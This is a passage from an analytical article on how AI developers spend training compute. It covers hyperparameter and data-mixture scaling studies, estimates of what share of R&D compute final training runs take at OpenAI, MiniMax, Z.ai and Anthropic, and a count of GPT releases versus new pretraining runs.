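learning rate = 1.79 × (10⁹)^(−0.713) × (10¹¹)^(0.307) ≈ 0.0016

batch size = 0.58 × (10¹¹)^(0.571) ≈ 1.1 million tokens

Training would then take about 90,000 steps.

### How close the formula comes

Li and colleagues left that setting out of the fit to test the formula. The formula's two hyperparameter values came within 0.094% of the lowest loss among the 120 models they trained there. Those 120 runs processed 12 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the study's total.

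Loss changes so little around the best settings that much worse guesses also do fairly well. The study compared the Step Law with older formulas, including those from OpenAI (2020), DeepSeek (2024) and a group led by Tomer Porian (2024). All of them came within 1% of the best loss, even though their learning rates differ by a factor of six. The last column below shows the results of the same formulas for a model of SmolLM3's size and training length.

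| Formula | Learning rate, 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Loss above the best found | Learning rate, 3 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.0003 | 0.95% | 0.0002 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0008 | 0.93% | 0.0004 |
| Porian | 0.0021 | 0.37% | 0.0014 |
| Step Law | 0.0016 | 0.09% | 0.0032 |

A 1% difference in loss is not negligible, but other choices can matter more. When Li and colleagues changed the shape of a 429-million-parameter model, for instance by using fewer but wider layers, the best loss they reached varied by 2%.

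The formulas differ much more for SmolLM3, where the highest learning rate is 16 times the lowest. Hugging Face used 0.0002. The Step Law's 0.0032 goes with a batch of 16 million tokens, and large batches generally allow higher learning rates, which may explain part of the gap. But the Step Law's rate also rises with the amount of data, while DeepSeek's falls as compute grows. OpenAI's formula would reach a learning rate of zero at about 12 billion parameters, so it fails outside the range it came from. The Step Law's own test was a short extrapolation, since the study also included 1-billion-parameter models trained on 57 billion tokens, so it is weak evidence about a run with 100 times as much data.

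Some of the disagreement comes from a third setting, the learning rate at the end of the run. Training programs usually lower the learning rate during a run, often to a tenth of its peak. Li and colleagues lowered it to 0.00001 regardless of the peak, and found that this made the best peak higher. A formula for one hyperparameter therefore depends on how the others are set.

Within the range of sizes tested, the Step Law also worked well on other kinds of models and data. Its predicted settings gave a loss within 0.5% of the best for mixture-of-experts models and within 0.25% for three other data mixtures, one of them 57% code.

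### Fitting a curve and picking a winner

Most of the 3,700 models were trained to find which values of the two hyperparameters gave the lowest loss, and none was a candidate for release. The best values for dense models determined the five constants in the formulas. The formulas then give values of both hyperparameters for models on which nobody has run a sweep.

A team that picks its best run can choose only a setting it has tried, and the other runs are of little further use. A fitted curve can predict a good setting between or beyond the ones tried, and it remains useful for later models. Those predictions can also be wrong, as OpenAI's formula shows.

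The runs behind a model are harder to count when its developer takes the learning rate from the Step Law. The developer needs no sweep of its own, so its records would show no runs for a choice based on thousands of them. The number of runs also doesn't measure how many bits of selection they supplied, because all 3,700 together fix only a few numbers, and near the best settings, more precision hardly improves the model.

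### Swarms that set the data mixture

Developers also fit curves to decide how much of each data source to use. With 64 sources, there are too many combinations to test in a grid, so they train a *swarm* of tiny proxy models on different mixtures. They then fit a formula that predicts benchmark results from the proportions and use it to calculate which mixture should do best.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. Their proxy models have 30 million parameters and train on 3 billion tokens. For each benchmark task, they fit the formula

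error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the proportions of the m sources. The error measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers. The fit needs at least m + 1 runs, and Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1), which is 75 for 24 sources and 195 for 64. Some earlier researchers had assumed that the number would grow with the square of the number of sources.

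They also used a swarm of 128 proxies to compare taking the best proxy's mixture with fitting various formulas. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture, and the formula above gave the best one. But a search for the best predicted score also finds mixtures whose performance the formula overestimates, and the mixture with the best predicted score did worse in the larger model than one they had moved part of the way back towards the sources' natural proportions.

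Developers add, remove and revise sources as they work, so they have to repeat the calculation. Chen and colleagues simulated five such updates, which took the number of sources from 24 to 64. Starting from scratch each time took 832 proxy runs. Keeping the old proportions among unchanged sources, and treating those sources as a single block, took 216 runs, about a quarter as many, and achieved 95% of the improvement. Recalculating some of the unchanged sources as well took 272 runs and achieved 98%.

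How informative a run is also depends on which mixture it tests. A swarm usually tests random mixtures scattered around the sources' natural proportions. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) instead gave almost every source either its maximum share or nothing. To compare the two methods, they trained 1,024 proxies on mixtures of 24 sources and 2,048 on mixtures of 288, splitting each set evenly between the methods.

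Both swarms worked with 24 sources, but with 288, no formula could predict well from the usual swarm, even with all 1,024 of its proxies, because the mixtures were too similar. Half of the LinMix swarm gave a better fit. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the LinMix mixture answered 61.5% of questions correctly on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 54.1% for the natural proportions and 55.0% for the best older method.

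A fitted mixture can also make a model worse. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the natural proportions scored 21.4% on school mathematics problems. LinMix raised the score to 33.7%, but an older method called RegMix lowered it to 13.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run at this size.

### What the swarms cost

Baniecki and colleagues report how long each kind of run took on Nvidia GH200 chips, so we can compare a swarm with the model it served. The figures exclude the time spent evaluating the proxies.

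| Swarm for one method | GPU-hours for the swarm | Larger model | GPU-hours for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 proxies, 30 million parameters | 100 | 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 233 |
| 1,024 proxies, 60 million parameters | 720 | 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 233 |
| 512 proxies, 100 million parameters | 1,330 | 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 1,700 |

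The swarm for 288 sources took three times as much compute as the target model. That would be hard to justify for a single small model, but a swarm doesn't have to grow with its target. Baniecki and colleagues estimate that a swarm of 30-million-parameter proxies would add only 4% to the compute needed to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. But in their own test with a model of that size, they used larger proxies because tiny ones might have been too weak at mathematics and code. That swarm took 78% as many GPU-hours as the model.

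The study's swarms used 6,600 GPU-hours to train 7,168 proxies, while its 44 larger models took about 25,000 GPU-hours. The proxies made up 99% of the runs and used about a fifth of the training compute. The whole project, including evaluation, preliminary work and failed jobs, took about 51,000 GPU-hours.

At the same speed, the 832 proxy runs in the Olmix simulation would take about 500 GPU-hours. Pretraining experiments for Olmo 3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours, so even dozens of sets of runs like this would account for very little of that total.

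### How often small models choose the right data

Swarms and ablations are useful only if the options rank in roughly the same order on small models as on large ones. Developers rarely check this, because they would have to train the large model on the rejected options too. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) checked it in *DataDecide* for 25 data recipes, which differed in their sources and in how strictly the text was filtered and deduplicated. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on every recipe with three random seeds each. This made 1,050 models, although they stopped most of the repeat runs early. The project took about 820,000 H100-hours, more than all 813 development runs behind the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo models combined.

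The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the recipe that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten benchmarks. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better recipe about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using roughly 2% of the compute of a full-size run. Some of the errors were probably near-ties, since repeating a 1-billion-parameter run with a new seed could change its score on a benchmark by a couple of percentage points.

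Accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark and on how the researchers scored it. Small models get almost every programming problem wrong, so counting correct answers doesn't separate good data from bad. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct answers, they could predict about 80% of the comparisons on two programming benchmarks. Scoring by probability did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, where the small models' predictions remained close to chance.

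*DataDecide* also tested curve fitting, training models of several sizes on each recipe and extrapolating the trend to 1 billion parameters. None of the eight versions of this method beat ranking the recipes at one small size with the same compute. These results seem to conflict with Olmix's because the two studies fitted different kinds of curve. Olmix fitted one curve across all the mixtures, so each run helped to predict the others. *DataDecide* fitted a separate curve to each recipe, without using data from the other 24, so the researchers had to divide the compute among several smaller models for every recipe.

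Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that *DataDecide* used the same hyperparameters for every recipe. In practice, developers tune the final model's hyperparameters to the data they have chosen, so the best dataset is the one that produces the best model after tuning. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one dataset, and a small increase in the learning rate reversed which version produced the better model.

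A simplified calculation for one training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, then

change in test loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

where a measures how well the step points towards lower test loss, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss works against it. If dataset 1 has both a larger a and a larger b than dataset 2, it does better at low learning rates and worse at high ones. The order reverses at η = 2(a₁ − a₂) ÷ (b₁ − b₂).

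Wang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing datasets at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the larger models separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, those correlations correspond to ranking about 78% and 88% of pairs of recipes correctly. The 78% is close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, despite the objection to that paper's method.

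The Step Law worked on several data mixtures, which can be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the best learning rate depends on the data. An error of 0.25% in the loss is small when setting a learning rate, but it could be enough to reverse the order of two similar datasets. Ablations that hold the learning rate fixed, as SmolLM3's data tests did, can therefore rank datasets in the wrong order.

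The largest models in both studies have about 1 billion parameters. An increase from 150 million to 1 billion is roughly sevenfold, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 64 times as many active parameters as the model used for some of its ablations. Neither study measured how often experiments on small models lead to the right choice across so large a gap.

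## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: what share of compute the final runs take

Frontier companies don't publish GPU-hours for each stage of training, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. For a few of them, however, outsiders know roughly how much the company spent on research-and-development (R&D) compute and can estimate what its released models cost to train. Denain and Wu made this comparison for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

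| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The last two columns give the shares in dollars. Olmo 3's final runs took 17.8% of its GPU-hours, within the range of these estimates. But the Allen Institute measured its own chip use, while each share in the table depends on several guesses.

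### OpenAI's research bill

The OpenAI figure comes from a breakdown that Epoch AI published in 2025. The Information and The New York Times reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on serving customers and $1 billion on research compute. Journalists had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. It is unclear how OpenAI separates training from research, and Epoch AI added the two together.

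Epoch AI adjusted the $1 billion because OpenAI had amortized it over "multiple years", meaning that it had spread the cost over several years' accounts. If a company spends $2 billion in 2024 and spreads it over two years, its 2024 accounts show only $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed OpenAI had done this, so it estimated spending at $2 billion for research and $5 billion for all R&D compute.

The assumption could be wrong in two ways. OpenAI may have used a longer period, in which case it spent more than $2 billion. The 2024 charge may also include part of what it spent on research in earlier years, in which case it spent less. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If research spending grew at that rate and OpenAI spread each year's spending S evenly over n years, then

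2024 charge = (S ÷ n) × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …), with n terms in the second bracket

Setting the charge to $1 billion gives the research spending for 2024. The table compares this with Epoch AI's simpler method, keeping final runs at $480 million:

| Amortization period | Research spending, no earlier years in the charge | Final runs' share | Research spending, with earlier years | Final runs' share |
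|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.0 billion | 12.0% | $1.0 billion | 12.0% |
| 2 years | $2.0 billion | 9.6% | $1.5 billion | 10.7% |
| 3 years | $3.0 billion | 8.0% | $2.1 billion | 9.5% |
| 4 years | $4.0 billion | 6.9% | $2.7 billion | 8.4% |
| 5 years | $5.0 billion | 6.0% | $3.3 billion | 7.6% |

Final runs take between 6% and 12% of compute in every case, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the accounting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's total cloud spending for 2024 as $6.8 billion, which is exactly $5 billion for R&D plus $1.8 billion for customers. This match would support the two-year assumption if the total came from a separate source, but the total may include the same assumption.

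### The cost of GPT-4.5

Most of the $480 million is the cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster that trained it than about the number of operations, so it multiplied chips by time and price. It gave a low and a high value for each, meaning that it saw a 10% chance of the truth being lower and a 10% chance of its being higher:

| | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
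| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The number of chips comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI thought that training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The middle column is the geometric mean of the other two, which suits quantities that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. With those values,

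63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The run would have taken about 185 million GPU-hours, or 22 times as many as the entire Olmo 3 project, experiments included.

Combining all the low values gives $130 million, and combining all the high ones gives $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million. Adding $90 million for the other models would put final runs at between 6% and 17% of R&D compute. The cost of this run adds more uncertainty to that share than the amortization period does.

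The share also depends on OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4.5. If the company had kept the model private, its training run would have counted as experiment compute, and the final runs' share would have been about 2%, even though the hardware and spending would have been the same.

### From FLOP to dollars

For OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into a cost. Denain and Wu did the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, using the conversion formulas given earlier.

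GPT-4o shows how the conversion works. Epoch AI put its training compute between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric mean of 2.24 × 10²⁵. With the H800's peak speed and 23% utilization, the middle of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining,

GPU-hours = 2.24 × 10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.23 × 3,600) ≈ 27 million

cost = 27 million × $2.12 ≈ $58 million

The estimates range from $12 million to $281 million, depending on the assumptions. The middle figure is probably a little high for OpenAI, because Denain and Wu chose the utilization for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. At 30% utilization, GPT-4o would have cost about $44 million.

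Denain and Wu combined these uncertain numbers in a Monte Carlo simulation. A program drew a random value for each input, calculated the total cost of a company's final runs, and repeated this 50,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. They reasoned that utilization and price depend mostly on the market and the period, so each draw used one value of each for all the models. This widens the range of results, because a high cost for one model can't offset a low cost for another.

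MiniMax's total is what it actually paid for R&D compute, but Denain and Wu had to guess the hourly price for its final runs, so any error in that price changes the final runs' share of the total. If the company paid $1.50 an hour instead of $2.12, its final runs cost 29% less than estimated, and their share falls by the same proportion.

The article gives two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which describes the simulation. The geometric means are 10% and about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning costs roughly three times as much under the appendix's range. For a model that used 90% of its FLOP for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning, the total cost would be 44% higher with the appendix's range than with the main text's. If Z.ai's 12.3% was calculated with the main text's range and all its models had that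 split, switching to the appendix's range would raise the share to almost 18%.

MiniMax trained its M2 model with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. For 8-bit training, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which cuts the cost of each operation by about a third at the same utilization.

### What the Chinese companies disclosed

MiniMax and Z.ai both went public on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Each first had to publish a prospectus with detailed accounts, and both reported their R&D compute there. For OpenAI, outsiders had only press reports.

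A company pays for most of the compute behind a model before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with a release period one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with releases from October 2024 to September 2025. The one-quarter lag is a rule of thumb, and if a model took longer to reach the public, this method would count its cost in the wrong period. That error matters most when spending is growing quickly.

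The totals may also be too low. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of both companies' spending, based on the same prospectuses, puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give almost the same figure for twelve months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. If it spent at the 2025 rate in that quarter, the twelve-month total would be $189 million and the final runs' share would be 17%.

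The breakdown puts Z.ai's spending at $183 million for the first half of 2025. That leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million total for the previous six months, so spending would have grown more than fivefold. If it had only doubled, the total would be about $275 million and the final runs' share just under 10%.

Z.ai's figure also leaves out the equipment that the company owns or leases. It counts only fees paid to outside providers of compute, and the prospectus doesn't break out how much of the equipment cost was for R&D. Denain and Wu think outside providers supplied most of Z.ai's R&D compute, but counting the rest would raise the total and again lower the final runs' share.

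### The effect of one video model

MiniMax makes both video and language models, and the largest uncertainty in the estimate for the company is the cost of Hailuo 02, a video generator. Denain and Wu put this cost at $18 million, with a 90% chance that it lies between $5 million and $51 million. They consider $18 million reasonable because the Hailuo line brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more to train the models that matter more to their business.

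Without the Hailuo models, final runs take 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute, or about $17 million. Adding Hailuo 02 would raise the share to between 16% and 48%, depending on where the model's cost falls within its range. MiniMax's apparent lead over the other two companies therefore depends largely on that one poorly known cost.

Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low an estimate for language models, because they removed Hailuo's final runs but left its experiments in the total. If Hailuo's experiments and final runs together took 32.7% of R&D compute, equal to Hailuo's share of revenue, then MiniMax spent about $95 million of its R&D compute budget on its other models, and 18% of that went to those models' final runs.

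The estimate for OpenAI has a similar problem with Sora Turbo, the company's video generator. Epoch AI put its training compute at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredfold range. At the top of that range, with middle values for utilization and price, training it would have cost $260 million, several times as much as GPT-4o.

### What the rest of the money bought

Between 77% and 90% of R&D spending at the three companies went to something other than final runs, and only part of that paid for experiments in the ordinary sense. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. This spending also includes idle chip time, final runs outside the chosen release dates, and models that the companies trained for particular customers and did not release publicly. Denain and Wu doubt that these customer models make much difference,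 because they were probably small modifications of released ones.

Synthetic data could account for much of the remainder. For Olmo 3, generating it took slightly more energy than all the final runs. At the same ratio, OpenAI would have spent about $500 million on synthetic data in 2024, but nothing published shows whether it did.

The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs is weak evidence of how many training recipes it tried. At $2.12 per GPU-hour, that money would pay for either 11 more runs the size of GPT-4.5 or 2.5 million runs of 840 GPU-hours, the average in the Allen Institute's earlier study.

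Dollars also exaggerate the amount of computation in experiments, because their utilization is usually lower. If final runs take a share s of spending, and utilization in everything else is r times what it is in final runs, then

final runs' share of FLOP = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × r)

No company has published r. The table shows the results if it is a half or a third:

| Company | Share of spending | Share of FLOP, r = 1/2 | Share of FLOP, r = 1/3 |
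|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 24% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 47% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 30% |

Final runs remain a minority of compute in every case. They would make up half of OpenAI's FLOP only if its chips were more than nine times as busy in final runs as in the rest of its R&D. For MiniMax, a factor of 3.4 would be enough, so it is less certain that final runs took a minority of its computation.

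### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, and much of what it tries will fail. A company some way behind can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, study how their models behave, or learn that something is possible. It can also train on text from the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu reason that followers should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute.

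MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction. There is also evidence that MiniMax learned from a leader, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, a larger number than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6% and doesn't clearly fit. The evidence that Z.ai distilled anything is weak. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but a model could pick that up from AI-written text on the web.

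Denain and Wu consider the result inconclusive, and MiniMax's figure supports it less than it appears to. Without Hailuo, the 90% range for MiniMax's share is 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes the central estimates for all three companies. Distillation can also raise the final runs' share of compute even if a company runs just as many experiments. When MiniMax trains on answers from Claude, Anthropic has supplied the compute to generate them, so MiniMax needs less of its own for synthetic data.

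The open developers' figures don't settle the question either. Hugging Face took parts of SmolLM3's recipe from other companies' published work, and the main run took 63% of the compute listed in its pretraining table. The Allen Institute was also behind the frontier, but its final runs took only 17.8%. It exists partly to publish research, so it had reasons to run experiments that a company trying to catch up cheaply would skip.

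The share of spending that goes to final runs is in any case a poor test of how much followers save on experiments, because followers also train smaller models. OpenAI spent 41 times as much as MiniMax on everything besides final runs, and 24 times as much as Z.ai, but it also spent 15 to 18 times as much on final runs. A follower could spend far less on experiments than the leader and still have the same share, if its final runs were smaller by the same factor. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent on experiments to reach the same level of capability, counting the leader's spending only up to the date when it first reached that level. The prospectuses and press reports don't give enough information to calculate this.

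### Anthropic's 2026 filing

Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

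Most of that went to R&D. Serving customers took less than a third, by an estimate reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If R&D took all of the rest, it used at least $6 billion. The cost of the service Anthropic sold to customers points to a slightly higher amount. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts that cost at $2.4 billion, and even if all of it was compute, about $6.5 billion remains. Anthropic therefore probably spent more on R&D compute in six months than OpenAI did in all of 2024.

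Kahn also writes that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D. That can't be right, because it is more than the company's total compute bill. The figure is almost certainly the whole R&D budget, including salaries. R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's R&D spending for the same six months at $9.74 billion and compares it with the research budgets of drug companies.

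R&D also took most of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which makes R&D's share 60%. The share was probably between 67% and 73% in the first half of 2026. The two estimates come from different kinds of accounts, so the increase may not be real.

None of these figures separates final runs from other R&D, so they can't show what share of compute final runs take. If final runs took 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute, roughly the share at OpenAI, the company would have spent between $600 million and $650 million on them in the first half of 2026. Checking that would require an estimate of the FLOP or the cluster used to train each Claude model, like the one Epoch AI made for GPT-4.5.

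Even with such estimates, it would be hard to match models with spending. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion of the first half's $8.9 billion for the first quarter. The filing has no full accounts for the third quarter, but Josh You estimates that compute spending was nearly $10 billion. Moving a six-month window forward by one quarter would therefore raise the total to about $15.6 billion. If R&D made up the same fraction of that total, the share taken by the same final runs would be more than 40% smaller.

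In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed regular figures on how compute is allocated and gave a first set of its own. Safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and R&D done by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither category corresponds to final runs. A single week would also be a bad basis for estimating the share taken by final runs, which could be very high during a large run and close to zero the week after it ended.

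OpenAI's later figures cover all its compute. It spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts its 2026 commitment at about $50 billion, seven times the 2024 total. If R&D still took 74% of the 2026 commitment, and final runs still took 9.6% of R&D, OpenAI would spend about $3.5 billion on final runs in 2026, enough for nine runs that each cost as much as GPT-4.5's.

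## The GPT series: counting releases and full-scale training runs

The number of generations behind OpenAI's current model depends on what counts as a generation. If every named release counts, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, belongs to the 21st generation of a line that began with GPT-1 in 2018. If only new pretraining runs count, it belongs to roughly the ninth, and if only changes of design count, it belongs to the fifth.

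### Three ways to count

The table has one row for each version number. It also includes o1 and o3, which OpenAI named differently but developed from the same line. It leaves out smaller versions such as GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna. Entries marked "probably" are inferences.

| Release | Date | New pretraining run? | Change of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Yes | Transformer network pretrained on text |
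| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Yes | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Yes | |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | Probably | Post-training on human ratings |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | Unclear | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Probably | Text, images, sound and video in one model |
| o1 | December 2024 | Probably not | Reinforcement learning for long reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes | |
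| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Unclear | |
| o3 | April 2025 | Probably not | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Unclear | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Probably not | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Unclear | |
| GPT-5.3 | February 2026 | Probably not | |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Probably not | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes | |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Probably not | |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | Probably | Looped transformer |
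| GPT-6.1 | September 2026 | Probably not | |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Probably not | |

That makes six established pretraining runs and three probable ones. If all four unclear cases also had new runs, the total would be 13.

The early runs are easy to identify because each whole-number version up to GPT-4 used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). For the later runs, the best evidence comes from the press. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* identifies both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as new base models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described GPT-5.5 as a new base in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), when it was still codenamed Spud.

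If The Next Web's title is literally true, no model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 had a new base. But a model that wasn't "fully retrained" could still have been partially retrained. GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, so it wasn't simply GPT-4.5 with more post-training. It may share a base with GPT-4o or o3, or have one that OpenAI never announced. Some outsiders guess from prices and hardware that GPT-5.2 had a larger base than GPT-5.

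The evidence for a new pretraining run is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. The model came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits years of work on pretraining. The model's looped design, in which text passes through the same layers several times, makes a new pretraining run very likely, although a large run could in principle consist mostly of reinforcement learning.

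GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, according to the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-4.5's training probably took between 90 and 165 days, and a run of that length to produce a new base for GPT-6.2 would have had to start before GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI could have done that, but more post-training on the existing base is the simpler explanation. The new model costs 20% less to use, as Willison (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol*. The lower price could reflect a smaller network, but it could also reflect cheaper hardware or a commercial decision.

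The count of designs is the most subjective of the three. Someone who looks only at the network's structure might count two, the original transformer and the looped one. Someone who includes GPT-4's ability to read images and the router GPT-5 used to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model would count seven.

### One base, several releases

Post-training is much quicker than pretraining, as in the Olmo 3 timeline, so a developer can improve and release the same base model several times. Brockman says OpenAI works this way, first producing a base model and then building a series of improvements on it.

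A later release can have a smaller final run than an earlier one. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September of that year, the methods behind reasoning models such as o1 made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, from then on, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million.

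Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, the cost of a run falls from $202 million to $22 million. These figures are illustrative and aren't estimates of what GPT-5 cost.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until it had used as much compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning experiments are slower and more expensive on a larger model, good training problems take time to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result as GPT-5.

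GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably didn't cut back on the experiments that preceded it. The company's spending on R&D compute was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 likely took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5. The size of a final run is therefore a poor guide to how much experimentation came before it.

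Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training couldn't keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year. The prediction was right if OpenAI's description of its largest run is accurate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Brockman saying that no earlier OpenAI run had used more than 100,000 GPUs. That fits Epoch AI's range of 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for GPT-4.5, and the chips in the new cluster are also faster.

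### Time per generation

The frequency of OpenAI's releases has increased much more than the frequency of its pretraining runs. The table below excludes the model that starts each period and counts only established and probable pretraining runs.

| Period | Releases | Months per release | Pretraining runs | Months per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to November 2022 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| November 2022 to August 2025 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
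| August 2025 to November 2026 | 9 | 1.7 | 2 | 7.5 |

Releases now come about ten times as often as in the first period, and new bases a little over twice as often, though the figure for new bases comes from only two runs. If the unclear cases were counted as new bases, there would have been one about every five months since late 2022, and the rate would have hardly changed between the second period and the third.

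The time between whole-number versions shows no steady trend. The gaps from GPT-1 to GPT-6 were 8, 15, 34, 29 and 13 months. Over the same period, the design changed at intervals of 53, 18, 7 and 21 months.

These gaps don't measure how long a generation takes to develop. Brockman told Kantrowitz that maybe two years of research had gone into GPT-5.5. That research would have begun in spring 2024, about when OpenAI probably started training GPT-4.5, so its first months could not have drawn on the results of that run. The generations overlap, so a lesson from one model may come too late to affect the next.

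### Abandoned, renamed and delayed runs

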